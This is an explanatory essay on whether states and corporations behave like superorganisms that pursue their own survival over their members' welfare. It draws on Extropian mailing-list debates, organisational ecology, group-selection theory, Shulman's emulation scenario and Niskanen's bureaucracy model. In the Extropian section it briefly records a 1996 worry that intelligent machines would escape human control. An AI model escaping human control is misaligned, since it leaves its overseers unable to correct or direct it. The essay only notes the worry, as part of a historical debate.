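# Governments and Corporations as Superorganisms: Do Institutions Put Their Own Survival Above Their Members' Welfare?

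## The question and where it comes from

People set up governments and companies to serve citizens, owners, customers and sometimes staff. Political theorists have long asked whether these institutions go on serving people or mostly keep themselves going, and biologists, economists and philosophers have since taken up the question with their own methods. Some writers think a state or a large company behaves like an organism, which preserves itself at the expense of its parts when it has to. Others think an organisation has no interests, and that particular people benefit from whatever it does.

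The usual example comes from the 1990s, when large American companies were dismissing staff in great numbers. *Systemic Shock*, a chapter of Gregory Rawlins's *Moths to the Flame* from the middle of that decade, put the losses at technology firms like IBM, AT&T and Xerox at about half a million people within a few years, and the total for all American corporations at about two million a year, many of them in white-collar jobs. A short argument starts from cases like these:

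1. A company dismisses thousands of its employees to raise its share price.
2. The dismissals leave those employees worse off.
3. So the company does not act for the people in it.
4. If a company does not act for the people in it, it acts for itself.
5. So the company acts for itself, which is to say, for its own survival.

The step from "not for its workers" to "for itself" depends on line 4, which is easy to leave out because the conclusion seems to follow directly from line 3. Line 4 holds only if the company acts for nobody else, and it might act for its shareholders, since line 1 mentions a share price. A commenter on *The UFAI among us*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong (UFAI is short for "unfriendly AI"), held that a firm's aim of making money is really its shareholders' aim of making money. On that account, Apple's employees, much like its customers, have market power that can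 change what Apple does, but they do not set its goal.

Rawlins's chapter points to a different party, the executives, who saw that cheap computers could do the work of middle managers and that replacing them would be profitable, and so replaced them. The chapter attributes about eight hundred thousand of the lost jobs to the end of the Cold War and some to robots and cheaper foreign labour. It attributes most of the permanent losses to computers, but gives no breakdown to support this. The argument cannot rely on line 4 until evidence shows who actually gained from the layoffs.

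### What the words mean

An *institution* here is an organisation, such as a state, agency or company, whose roles and rules outlast the people in it. In a set of lecture slides, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers describes people as essential but replaceable parts of such organisations, and uses Apple as an example. Steve Jobs and others founded the company in 1976. It replaced him in 1985, brought him back in 1997, and replaced him again after his death in 2011.

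An institution's *constituents* are the people it is said to exist for or is made of. They include citizens, employees, shareholders and customers, whose interests often clash, so the word is of little use unless the writer specifies which group is meant. In the layoff argument, for example, the "people in it" are the employees. The LessWrong commenter thought that shareholders most directly make up Apple, and on that reading line 3 does not follow from the first two lines.

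A *superorganism* is a group whose members are so tightly integrated that the group functions as one organism. The term comes from the study of ants. *Superorganism*, a chapter of Bloom's popular book *The Lucifer Principle* (1995), credits it to the American entomologist William Morton Wheeler, who watched ants greet each other on their paths, pass each other regurgitated food and settle into different jobs. What any single ant did seemed to matter less than what the colony did, and the colony fed itself, got rid of its waste and defended itself much as a single animal would. Bloom also describes a chamber of insect bureaucrats inspecting deliveries, which suggests that he takes some liberties in his account. Biologists have since argued about which groups meet the standard, and the vividness of the comparison doesn't settle whether any human institution does.

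"The company pursues its own survival" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them.

- Somebody intends it. A finance director cuts staff because otherwise the firm will run out of cash by spring, and she wants the firm to last.
- The institution behaves as if somebody intended it, though nobody does. Each official in an agency wants to keep his own post and budget, and the sum of their efforts is an agency that resists closure whichever way the threat comes.
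- Selection has left only institutions that behave so. Selection is the process by which some kinds of institution last or spread while others disappear, whether or not anyone intends it. If firms set their cash reserves more or less at random and a recession kills the ones with thin reserves, the firms still standing will look prudent, and perhaps none of them was trying to be.

Each reading needs different evidence. Minutes and testimony can show that a director meant to save the firm. Showing that an institution behaves as if it sought to survive requires observing it under changing threats and checking that it repeatedly returns to safety. A claim about selection concerns a population, so it requires evidence from firms that failed as well as those that survived. The distinction matters because evidence of selection is easily mistaken for evidence of a will to survive.

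What a firm does commonly differs from what the people in it want. *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, imagines a maker of car batteries whose inventor believes in technology, whose workers have families to support, whose chief executive would like a bigger yacht, and whose shareholders are saving for retirement. None of them has the company's survival as a final goal, but all of them have some reason to want it to last a while longer, and that may be enough for the company to behave as if it wanted to survive.

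An institution might be pursuing survival, growth or *shareholder value*, the worth of a company to its owners, usually measured by share price plus dividends. These aims often conflict. A board that sells the company to a rival at a high price serves the owners but may end the company as a separate institution. A firm that borrows heavily to buy its competitors grows but becomes more likely to fail. Layoffs meant to raise the share price make a firm smaller, so on their face they are evidence that it is pursuing shareholder value rather than growth. Line 5 of the argument draws a conclusion about survival, which requires a further premise, for instance that firms with low share prices do not last.

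Even shareholder value is narrower than shareholders' welfare, since a company can raise its share price while polluting the air its shareholders breathe or ruining a competitor in which they may also own stock. States have no share price, so the remaining goals to consider for them are survival and growth in territory, staff or budget.

### The body politic, and Bloom's version of it

The comparison of a state with a living body is much older than the study of ants. Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) by describing the commonwealth as an artificial man, with sovereignty for its soul, magistrates for its joints, and reward and punishment for its nerves. Although this resembles the organism view, Hobbes says in the same passage that the artificial man's business is the safety of the people. His subjects agree to obey in order to be protected, and their duty to obey lasts only as long as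 the sovereign can protect them.

Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher and sociologist, took the comparison much further. In "The Social Organism" (1860) and later in *The Principles of Sociology*, he compared trade to the circulation of the blood and government to the nervous system. In an animal, he argued, feeling is concentrated in one part of the body, so it makes sense for the other parts to serve the whole. In a society, however, only the individual members feel, so Spencer concluded that society exists for their benefit rather than the reverse.

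The two best-known writers who compared the state to a body both stopped short of concluding, as people now do, that the state will sacrifice its members. The comparison alone does not show this. One also needs an account of what the state does when its interests and its members' interests diverge, or of why it has interests at all.

Bloom did not make Spencer's exception. His examples are slime moulds and sponges. The amoebae of a slime mould live apart while there is food, and crowd together into a stalk with spores at the top when there is none. If a live sponge is pushed through a sieve, the separated cells reassemble into a sponge within hours. Bloom thinks people are likewise components of a superorganism, because they cannot live completely apart from others. The premise is sound enough, but it supports less than he concludes from it. The need for groups is a reason to expect people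 to keep joining them, but it doesn't show whether a group will look after its members. People would have the same need if groups were run entirely for their members' good.

### The Extropians

Bloom's book was read by members of an e-mail list run by the Extropians. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) describes them as a California-centred group of futurists who wanted every technology as fast as possible and hoped to get rid of governments along the way. The list was small, but *An extropian festival* (Mindplex, 2026) counts Anders Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both later known for their work on the risks of AI, among its most active and influential members. The group's politics matter when reading what its members wrote about the state, because most of them already believed that governments do not care about people.

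In January 1998 somebody on the list asked what the real function of "gummint monsters" was. A member who signed himself EvMick answered with an admittedly rough summary of Bloom, in which governments are superorganisms that are to people what people are to cells, and are indifferent to what people think. Lorrey (1998), in *Re: We luv the guv't*, replied "Right on". Broderick (1998), in *Kemes R Us*, objected that Bloom's case rests on group selection, the theory that evolution favours traits because they help a group to outlast other groups, which Broderick regarded as thoroughly demolished.

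The most useful reply is from Sandberg (1998), in *Re: We luv the guv't*. He thought the summary seemed true and gave the example of Sweden, where voters choose a party and the party chooses who sits in parliament. He suggested that the summary might be true because such bodies "do not need to have our best interests at heart in order to prosper"; they only have to propagate their structure. This is the selection reading of "pursues its survival", which requires no will or plan. It also avoids most of Broderick's objection, because a party or a company can spread its structure by being copied, whatever is true of genes.

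This claim is weaker than EvMick's, though, because it leaves open how often institutions prosper by serving people, even if they can prosper without doing so. The Swedish example also fits a rival account at least as well, since a party that picks the members of parliament is a set of people in control.

Sandberg did not think the situation was hopeless. People could try to find a way around these bodies, which he expected to be very hard, or they could look for structures that benefit both themselves and their members. He suggested something "colonial" rather than unitary, but did not elaborate. (In zoology, a colonial animal such as a coral consists of individuals that are each still recognisably an animal.) In effect, he was proposing that people design institutions that succeed by serving their members.

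If selection makes institutions behave as they do, the amount of selection matters. Eighteen months earlier, the list had been arguing about Microsoft and whether society needed something like an immune system to stop one company from spreading everywhere. John K. Clark objected that any regulator able to restrain Microsoft would have to be more powerful than Microsoft. Rongey (1996), in *Re: The Extropian Principles*, added that the state was itself the great example of increasing returns, where being large makes it easier to grow. A company's increasing returns run out as it becomes bloated and slow, competitors close in, and it falls or downsizes. Rongey wrote that a state's only competitors are other states.

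This gives another way to see layoffs, as something competitors force on a firm. It also suggests that selection acts much faster on companies than on governments, so an argument from selection that works for IBM may not work for the Department of Agriculture. Rongey's claim about states is too strong because it leaves out revolt and secession, and in a democracy voters can remove a government while the state continues.

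Not everyone on the list thought that large institutions try to survive. In a September 1998 post, preserved in the collection by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Damien Sullivan described the market as a sea in which "superorganisms" form and dissolve. Companies in Silicon Valley broke up and their people regrouped in new ones. The American war economy of the 1940s came together against a threat and mostly dissolved when the threat was gone, and the effort to reach the Moon followed the same pattern. These cases are evidence against a general drive to survive, but they are somewhat selective, since NASA, the agency that ran the Moon programme, outlasted it.

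The same people were already arguing about intelligent machines, and companies came up repeatedly. In *Transforming Ourselves*, Musick (1996) worried that such machines would escape human control. Burkhead (1996), under the same heading, told him to broaden his idea of a machine, since governments and corporations are also human creations and are not always controllable. Burkhead added that Sun Microsystems was far more intelligent and powerful than he was, yet he did not consider it a threat to his existence. Neither man mentioned layoffs, but *Systemic Shock* linked them to intelligent machines. After describing the dismissals, it predicted that computers would move up the chain of command until companies and governments became "hiveminds" that persist no matter who is president. It added that boards and shareholders had already created something similar using people.

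By 2001 the disagreement was explicit. Bokov (2001), in *Re: Posthuman Politics*, called corporations and governments collective intelligences that are utterly indifferent to the welfare of individuals unless markets or laws compel them to notice it. Yudkowsky (2001) replied under the same heading that they were just human individuals, with no claim to goal-directed reasoning of their own. If Yudkowsky is right, corporations do not have minds, but this does not affect Sandberg's point, which does not depend on their having them. Bokov's "unless" is also a large concession, because it means that institutions must take notice of people whenever those people can withhold their money or their votes.

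Arguments like these have led to four views. The organism view is that institutions act to preserve themselves as wholes, whatever their members want. The control view is that institutions have no interests of their own and serve the people who control them. The dependence view is that institutions serve people to the extent that they need those people's work, money or consent. The group-agent view is that some institutions are real agents whose design sets their goals.

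## The view that institutions behave like organisms

Kuipers (2012) argues in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* that people already share the world with a second kind of intelligent being. He mainly means corporations, but also includes governments, unions and churches. He defines them as legal constructs that consist of other agents and can act on their own behalf, for instance by owning property or signing contracts. He likens their members to a person's cells.

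Kuipers follows a standard artificial intelligence textbook in defining an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. A large company easily meets this definition, and he thinks it also has the knowledge and reasoning that an intelligent agent needs. Some of the knowledge is in databases and memos, but most is in the minds and skills of the staff, including their sense of how people do things there. Part of the reasoning happens when someone proposes a decision and colleagues check it against the company's goals before anyone acts. The company keeps its goals and procedures when an employee leaves.

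Kuipers attributes the survival drive of companies to selection. Companies have no natural lifespan, but they can run out of money, or a larger company can take them over, and he holds that these conditions lead "naturally" to such a drive. The surviving companies will be those that accumulated wealth and protected it, partly by influencing voters. He also explains shareholder value in terms of survival. If shareholders sold in large numbers, the company would be in danger, so he counts persuading them to stay invested as one of its survival goals.

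That last step is weak because when a shareholder sells on the stock exchange, another investor buys, and the company's bank balance stays the same. A mass sale can endanger the company by lowering the share price far enough to attract a takeover, but this danger is less direct than Kuipers suggests. Companies also regularly return cash to their owners through dividends and share buy-backs, which is odd if wealth is, as he puts it, a corporation's lifeblood.

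Kuipers's main example is Apple's removal of Steve Jobs in 1985. He argues that Apple could not have removed Jobs if the two had been the same agent. He applies this argument only to large companies, and grants that a tiny one may be indistinguishable from its founder. He also anticipates the reply that some managers simply outmanoeuvred another. He accepts that the managers fought a political contest, but says this was how the corporation made its decision, much as competing signals among nerve cells settle what an animal does next.

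If both descriptions are true, Jobs's removal is not evidence for one over the other. It shows that Apple was distinct from Jobs, but not whether Apple was anything more than the people who removed him. Better evidence would be a decision that went against the wishes of everyone with the power to make it. Jobs's removal was not such a decision, because the chief executive, John Sculley, wanted it and the board backed him.

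One case in Kuipers's survey of company law fits his view badly. In its 1986 Revlon decision, the Delaware Supreme Court held that once the sale of a company is inevitable, the directors must get the highest price for the shareholders. They must therefore sell to the highest bidder even if that bidder plans to break the company up. Such cases reach the courts because boards often resist takeovers. This resistance looks like a company trying to preserve itself, but the judges' underlying worry was that the directors were protecting themselves.

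Kuipers claims much less than Bloom does. He doubts that a corporation could be conscious, denies that it is a person, and thinks that without feelings it can have no conscience. At worst, he expects people to end up like dairy cows, which are in no danger of extinction. He doesn't think even this is inevitable, because companies that treat people badly may do worse in the long run, and selection would then remove them. An institution's drive to survive would bring it into conflict with its constituents only where serving them does little to help it survive.

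### Selection without intention

By 2012 sociologists had been studying selection among organisations for decades. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), Hannan and Freeman proposed studying organisations as ecologists study species, through competition and selection across a whole population. They thought the usual explanation of organisational change, that managers adapt to new conditions, was incomplete because strong pressures hold an organisation's structure in place. An industry can change a great deal without any firm in it changing, if firms of one kind close and people found firms of another.

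In 1984 they went further and treated inertia as a product of selection. In Kelly and Amburgey's (1991) account of the theory, the people an organisation deals with want it to be reliable and to account for what it does. A medical provider, for instance, has to show that its doctors kept to accepted forms of treatment. To meet these demands, an organisation needs a structure that stays the same from day to day. Formal goals and standard routines provide that structure, which is then hard to change. Attempts to change the organisation's core make failure more likely. So if customers, courts and funders favour reliable organisations, the population comes to consist mostly of rigid ones.

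Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, later derived a version of this as a theorem. In a population of organisations that no newcomers enter, median inertia rises over time. The selection behind this rise is stronger where an organisation's parts are more intricately connected and its structure is more opaque.

Inertia is different from a drive to survive, though. An inert organisation would carry on as before even when it had to change to survive, possibly into bankruptcy. The theory also makes some layoffs harder to explain as self-preservation. A firm that removes whole layers of management is rebuilding its structure, which on Hannan and Freeman's account puts it at greater risk.

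Selection can also favour habits that look more like prudence, as in the earlier case of firms with large and small cash reserves, and a small calculation with invented figures shows how strongly. Suppose an industry starts with 1,000 cautious firms, which keep large reserves, and 1,000 bold ones, which do not. The founders picked their policies out of habit. Each year 5% of the cautious firms close and 10% of the bold ones, so after *t* years the numbers left are:

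cautious: 1,000 × 0.95^t  
bold: 1,000 × 0.90^t

After thirty years, about 215 cautious firms and 42 bold ones remain, so cautious firms' share of the industry has risen from half to about 84%. The industry's overall closing rate has fallen from 7.5% a year to about 5.8%, even though no firm has changed its policy or become safer.

The result depends on firms staying cautious or bold. The advantage of caution shrinks if cautious firms grow careless as they age, or if bold ones start saving in a recession. The result also depends on the population being closed. If founders start equal numbers of cautious and bold firms every year, the cautious share settles at two thirds, because a cautious firm lasts twenty years on average and a bold one ten.

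The calculation leaves out copying, which could matter more than closures. Founders imitate firms that have lasted, and managers carry methods from one employer to the next. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, compares an organisation's routines to genes, but notes that institutional knowledge also passes sideways between organisations. This copying could spread the cautious policy much faster than closures do, but it could just as well spread a bad policy that was fashionable. Without copying, selection can only filter the types that were there at the start. A habit can improve step by step only if firms copy it with small variations and the better variations last.

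The arithmetic would be the same whatever kept the safer firms open. They might equally survive because they treat their staff so well that good people stay, or because they have a government guarantee. So the calculation, like Sandberg's remark, does not show whether the institutions that last will sacrifice anybody.

Carroll (1996), in *Long-Term Evolutionary Change in Organizational Populations*, describes how he and Hannan compiled a record of the American car industry from 1885 to 1981 that includes the failures. They found 2,149 producers and more than 3,000 other attempts that never reached production. Leaving out small firms would have distorted the picture, since a cut-off of ten cars a year would have excluded the early Buick and Olds companies. Picking the winners by their capital would have been just as hard. The Williamson Motor Car Company had 100,000 dollars in capital in 1907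 and never made a car.

Populations counted in this way tend to grow slowly, then fast, then level off and decline. The pattern holds for newspapers, banks and labour unions as well as car makers. Carroll argues that this happens because people come to take a kind of organisation for granted as it becomes more common, which makes founding another one easier, but the organisations also compete for the same customers, workers or money. This is good evidence that populations of organisations have regular histories, but weaker evidence for the organism view, because the explanation depends on how many organisations there are and does not assume that any of them strives to survive. Carroll also says that the model assumes change comes mainly from organisations being replaced, so its success is not independent evidence that managers rarely adapt.

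### The biologists' test

An organism's parts work together as if for a common purpose, which distinguishes it from things that merely last, such as a granite boulder. Biologists disagree about when selection can give a group of animals such unity. Wenseleers (2009) recounts in *The Superorganism Revisited* that "superorganism", Wheeler's word for ant colonies, went out of favour in the 1970s and 1980s after researchers found that workers often manipulate reproduction in ways that benefit themselves but harm the colony.

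David Sloan Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober tried to revive the idea of the superorganism in 1989. Their case rests on group selection, a theory Broderick thought had been refuted. In *Levels of Selection*, Wilson (1989) argued that selection acts on a hierarchy of units, from genetic elements up to communities of several species, and that a unit resembles an organism to the degree that selection acts at its level. He complained that biologists could explain everything by self-interest only because they classed whatever evolves as self-interested.

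Another invented example shows how group selection works. Two groups have 100 animals each, with 80 helpers in the first and 20 in the second. Every animal benefits from the helpers around it, but helping reduces the helper's own number of offspring. In the first group, a helper leaves 2.4 offspring on average and a non-helper 2.6. In the second, the figures are 1.2 and 1.4. Non-helpers do better in both groups, so if offspring take after their parents, the share of helpers falls in both. But the first group leaves 244 offspring and the second only 136. Of these 380 offspring, 216 are helpers, so the share of helpers in the whole population rises from 50% to about 57%.

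An equation by the American theorist George Price separates the two effects:

Δp = cov(wᵢ, pᵢ) + E[cov(wᵢⱼ, pᵢⱼ)]

Here Δp is the change in the share of helpers in the whole population, pᵢ is their share in group *i*, and wᵢ is that group's average number of offspring divided by the population's average. The first term measures the extent to which groups with more helpers leave more offspring. The second does the same for individuals within each group, where pᵢⱼ is 1 for a helper and 0 for anyone else, and averages the result over the groups. In the example, the first term adds about 8.5 percentage points and the second subtracts about 1.7.

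Wilson and Sober treated groups as more or less organism-like depending on the balance between these terms. Gardner and Grafen argue in *Capturing the superorganism* (2009) that this confuses the level at which selection acts with the level at which adaptations appear. In the example, group selection wins, but each animal would still leave more offspring by not helping, so the groups are hardly units with a single purpose. As a harder test, Gardner and Grafen describe a group as an agent trying to maximise its own reproduction, then look for six mathematical links between that description and how selection changes gene frequencies. One link is that when selection has reached a stable resting point, every group should be doing as well as a group could.

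All six links hold when the members are clones, because selection cannot favour one member over another that is genetically identical, and a useful new gene appears in the whole group at once. Four links hold when the members differ but something completely suppresses competition among them, so that each can expect the same number of offspring and can do better only if the group does. The other two fail because the best group might need a particular mixture of members, and that mixture is not guaranteed to form. None of the six holds if members differ and can also compete.

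No real species meets these conditions perfectly, but Gardner and Grafen think the idea is still useful where competition within the group is negligible. They give the honeybee as a likely case, because workers police one another's reproduction so thoroughly that most colony traits make sense as ways of helping the colony reproduce. Sterile workers are neither necessary nor sufficient for a superorganism, though many biologists had taken them as the mark of one. A group of clones can qualify with no sterile members, and sterile workers can still be in conflict over the colony's ratio of males to females.

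Gardner and Grafen's test also rules out some loose uses of the comparison. In *Biology, Evolution and the Global Brain*, Bloom points to animals and people who fall ill when they are isolated or cannot control what happens to them, and interprets this as a self-destruct mechanism that rids the group of members who contribute little. Even if such deaths helped the group, the mechanism would not count as a group adaptation under this test unless selection had shaped it for the group's benefit, and Bloom does not show that it had. The illness might simply be an effect of prolonged stress.

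The organism view also needs a separate reason for putting survival first, because organisms often give up survival to reproduce, as a Pacific salmon does when it spawns and dies. In Gardner and Grafen's mathematics, the group maximises reproduction, though they say this choice of goal is largely arbitrary. An institution that resembled an organism very closely might therefore give up its own survival if it could leave enough successors.

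### Ants, soldiers and employees

In The New York Review of Books, a reviewer of Bert Hölldobler and E. O. Wilson's work on ants warns that an analogy cannot prove anything. Ant colonies depend on kinship, but that does not show that human societies do. The reviewer allows, however, that if the same mathematics describes two systems, people who study one can borrow from those who study the other. Gardner and Grafen's conditions make it possible to check how far this borrowing could go.

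| | Ant colony | Army | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | Usually close kin; full sisters share three quarters of their genes on average | Mostly strangers | Mostly strangers |
| Policing | In many species workers destroy eggs that other workers lay | Military courts and close supervision, but officers compete for promotion | Managers and auditors, but staff compete for pay and promotion |
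| Exit | Almost none; a worker cannot live long alone | Desertion is a crime | Staff can resign, and the company can dismiss them |
| Reproduction | Workers pass on their genes mainly through the colony's new queens and males | Soldiers have families of their own; the state raises new units | Employees have families of their own; people found new firms or copy old ones |

The army is the human case that most resembles an organism. It makes leaving very hard, and it gives soldiers in a unit the same food and much the same chance of being killed, so for a while each of them can do well only if the unit does. Wilson and Sober (1994) argue in *Reintroducing group selection to the human behavioral sciences* that people can build social arrangements that reduce differences in success within a group, which lets group selection matter even among large numbers of strangers. A platoon under fire is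 a fair example, though its situation is temporary and most of the soldiers hope to go home.

A company's employees are no more closely related than an army's soldiers, and a company is less able to police its members or keep them from leaving. Staff compete openly for promotion, and a manager can rise by enlarging a department that the company would be better off without. The second term of Price's equation, which measures selection within groups, is therefore large. The closure of badly run firms may still favour some habits over others, but competition inside each firm keeps favouring whatever advances a career there.

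Firms have auditors and armies have courts, but such policing does not show that institutions behave like organisms. Gardner and Grafen argue that policing is a cause of group adaptation and so cannot be one of its products. A honeybee that destroys another worker's egg favours her own closer relatives, which need not be best for the colony. Firms have auditors because owners, lenders or legislators insisted on them for their own reasons, and the organism view does not explain those reasons.

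People who use the comparison as an accusation tend to miss that the members of a true superorganism have little or nothing to gain by resisting. A skin cell that dies for the body loses nothing in evolutionary terms, because the body's other cells carry the same genes. Dismissed employees do lose, and they usually object. Mass layoffs are therefore poor evidence that a company is a superorganism, since they expose the kind of conflict that a superorganism has eliminated. They may still be evidence that a company sacrifices its employees for its owners' gain or its own survival.

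None of this refutes the survivor calculation, which doesn't assume that people in a firm share a purpose. Fragile institutions can disappear and leave durable ones behind, and the habits that made those last can harm people.

### Minds that would accept replacement

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes a case in which members might willingly sacrifice themselves for the group. A whole brain emulation is software that imitates a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's work. Nobody has made one of a human, but if somebody did, anyone with the file could copy it as cheaply as other software. Shulman argues that competition would then favour groups of copies whose members were ready to be deleted when that helped the group.

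His reason is that deletion would be very profitable. People work much better at some times than at others. The owner of an emulation could save it at its freshest, start a copy for each short task, delete the copy when the task was done, and give its computing power to another fresh copy. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times for jobs under an hour. The owner could also try different kinds of training on thousands of copies, keep the best result as the template for the next round, and delete the others.

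Copying emulations would drive wages down until they barely covered the cost of the computers. An emulation that refused deletion could then not pay for its hardware, because a group with even a modest productivity advantage would outbid it. Shulman expects such groups to dominate an unregulated market. He allows that regulation might prevent this, but thinks a country that restricted these groups could quickly fall behind one that did not.

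People who could be copied might agree to be deleted because of how they think about survival. Shulman draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, and that it matters little whether the later person is strictly the same one. To someone who believes this, being replaced by last night's copy is no worse than forgetting an evening. In a survey Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. Shulman points out that the survey did not ask about copies that exist side by side. Others might accept deletion for a cause, like a soldier who is willing to die for her country and knows that another copy will take up her commitments.

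Being identical would not be enough without some such belief. Two copies of a selfish man would each want the computer for himself. Cloned cells cooperate because a long history of selection has shaped them to, whereas a copied human mind would start with motives that evolved among people who were not clones. Shulman's partial answer is that an emulation about to split into two copies, if it cares equally about both, has a reason to make each care about the other before it splits. Whoever chooses which brains to copy could also pick volunteers who already hold the right views.

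With those motives in place, Gardner and Grafen's conditions would nearly hold. The copies start out the same and are deleted soon, before experience can make their values diverge. No copy gains by outdoing its neighbour, since a fresh copy of the same template will replace them both. Only the template persists and multiplies, so a copy that cares about lasting in that form must help the group.

A firm cannot arrange any of this. It hires adults whose values formed elsewhere, it cannot return them to an earlier state, and they have savings and families that do not depend on the firm lasting forever. When it replaces a clerk, the new clerk takes over the work but has a separate family and finances.

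## The view that institutions serve the people who control them

People in a firm still have their own families and finances, and therefore their own interests. According to the control view, an institution has no interests beyond these. On this view, when somebody says that the state wants more revenue, it is particular ministers or officials who want it, and they could be named.

This view uses methodological individualism, which explains what a group does by the actions of individuals and their reasons for acting. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber accepted that lawyers may have to treat a state or a company as a person with rights and duties. But he held that for sociologists there is "no such thing as a collective personality which 'acts'", only individual people, some of whom act in the institution's name.

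Weber was answering the "organic" school of sociology, whose members explained what people do by how it helps the whole society survive, much as a physiologist explains the liver by how it helps keep the body alive. He thought this was a good way, and sometimes the only way, to find out which activities need explaining. But officials, unlike cells, have reasons for what they do, and a sociologist who ignores those reasons discards evidence.

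Weber also conceded that people often act as they do because they believe that the state exists and that they ought to obey it. A soldier may die because of what he believes about his country, even if the country has no aims of its own.

The method also does not assume that people are selfish. Buchanan and Tullock (1962) used it in *The Calculus of Consent* to study voting and constitutions, and they assumed only that different people have different aims. The people in their models could be egoists, altruists or some mixture. Buchanan wrote in 1988 that the values of individuals are the only ones that matter because "these are the only values that exist" (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2017).

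Even if Buchanan was right, the view that institutions serve the people who control them requires a further claim, that the people who run an institution can turn it to their own advantage and usually do. Buchanan and Tullock themselves rejected the idea of a ruling class along with the idea of the state as an organism, and regarded government as machinery that free people might set up to benefit them all.

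### Officials and their budgets

The American economist William Niskanen developed the best-known model of self-serving officials, publishing a short version in 1968 and a book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*, in 1971. Miller and Moe describe the book as the most influential of the works that blame bureaucracy for overextended government.

Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, assumed that the head of an agency tries to get the largest possible budget. Most of what an official might want, such as a higher salary, a good reputation, power or jobs to hand out, is easier to get with a bigger budget. He thought this was true even of officials who mainly want to do good, and remarked that the most distinguished public servants of recent years had substantially increased their agencies' budgets.

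He also assumed that an agency offers the legislature a whole programme for a total sum, rather than selling by the unit as a shop would, so the legislature can only accept or refuse. Friedman explains in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* that, in this model, the agency knows what things cost and the legislature does not, so the agency can exaggerate the cost of any smaller programme until the big one looks like the sensible choice.

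A simple version with invented figures shows what follows. If Q is the amount of service, then:

benefit to the public = aQ − bQ²  
cost = cQ + dQ²

If a = 100, b = 1, c = 40 and d = 1, an extra unit adds about 100 − 2Q to the benefit and 40 + 2Q to the cost. The two are equal at 15 units, so the public does best there.

The agency produces more. The legislature would rather pay anything up to the full benefit than go without the service, so the agency can ask for a budget of 100Q − Q². This budget rises with output up to 50 units, but it also has to cover the cost, 40Q + Q². The largest output it can cover is 30 units, where 100Q − Q² = 40Q + Q².

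| | Best for the public | Agency's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 15 | 30 |
| Benefit | 1,275 | 2,100 |
| Cost | 825 | 2,100 |
| Net gain to the public | 450 | 0 |

At 30 units, one more unit of service costs about 100 and is worth about 40. The early units were worth far more than they cost, but the losses on the later units cancel that whole gain. An auditor would find no waste, because the agency produces all 30 units as cheaply as anyone could.

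Waste appears if the cost per unit does not rise with output. If every unit cost 40, the agency would stop at 50 units, where an extra one is worth nothing. Its budget would be 2,500 and its necessary costs 2,000. The head of the agency would have no reason to look for the 500 in waste, and some reason to hide it.

The model also explains why agencies last. In Niskanen's example, consumers gain 5,000 from a competitive industry, and its suppliers of labour and materials gain 1,250. When an agency provides the same service, consumers gain nothing and suppliers gain about 3,470. Niskanen therefore expected the pressure to continue an agency, or a war, to come mainly from the agency and its suppliers.

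Much of this depends on the take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose the legislature paid 55 for each unit and let the agency decide how many to produce. The agency could cover its costs only up to 15 units, so even an ambitious head would stop there, at the amount best for the public. But the legislature would have to know the agency's costs to set the price at 55. One of Niskanen's remedies was to let agencies compete to provide one another's services, so that the legislature could compare their offers.

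Tests of the model have given mixed results. Under the model, an agency like the one in the table gets a larger budget when its costs fall. If c falls from 40 to 30, its output rises to 35 and its budget rises from 2,100 to 2,275. *Budget Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (1981) compared a prediction of this kind, and another about agencies' demand for labour, with existing research on government activity and found support for neither. The political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal found better support in Oregon, where school boards had to put their budgets to a local vote. Spending tended to be higher in districts where a "no" vote would have left too little money to open the schools, as one would expect if the boards used the threat of closure to get more than most voters wanted.

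Niskanen later moved towards models in which officials care about slack, the difference between their budget and the lowest cost of doing the work. In the example, slack is largest at 15 units, which is the right amount to produce. An official who cared only about slack would therefore produce that amount, but charge 1,275 for a service that costs 825. Niskanen still expected output to be too high in general, as it would be if officials also valued size.

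In the "bureau-shaping" model of the British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy, senior officials want interesting policy work close to ministers rather than large agencies, so they are willing to hand routine work to others and accept a smaller budget. Dunleavy (2019), in *The bureaucracy as an interest group*, expects the results to vary between agencies. Top officials in defence may supply too much, while those in welfare may cut too far or let queues build up.

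Evidence from senior officials casts doubt on a case that seemed to fit this model well, the British reform that from 1988 moved much of the ministries' routine work into separate "Next Steps" agencies. *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall* (Marsh, Smith and Richards, 2000) drew on interviews with 77 serving and retired senior officials from four departments. None of them thought the policy work of the top official in each ministry had increased, and over 80% thought the management work had. Politicians, above all the prime minister, pushed for the reform, and many officials had underestimated it. Some disliked the changes but accepted them because they thought an elected government should get its way.

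Officials may flatter themselves in interviews, and Marsh and colleagues acknowledge that some economists give such evidence little weight. If the officials' accounts are roughly right, they count against both Niskanen and Dunleavy, because the officials controlled less than either theorist assumes. A defender of the control view could reply that Margaret Thatcher was in control instead, but would then have to show that the reform served her and that she was not simply doing what her voters wanted.

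### Managers and owners

In 1932 the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* that owning a large American company no longer meant running it. They classified 44% of the 200 largest companies outside finance, with 58% of the group's wealth, as controlled by their managers. In these companies nobody held enough shares to dictate who sat on the board. The managers proposed the directors, and thousands of scattered shareholders mostly signed the voting forms mailed to them.

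It makes sense for a small shareholder to sign. Somebody who studies the accounts and organises a revolt bears the whole cost but gets only a tiny part of any gain, and selling the shares is much easier. Adam Smith made a related complaint in 1776, that directors could not be expected to watch over other people's money as anxiously as their own.

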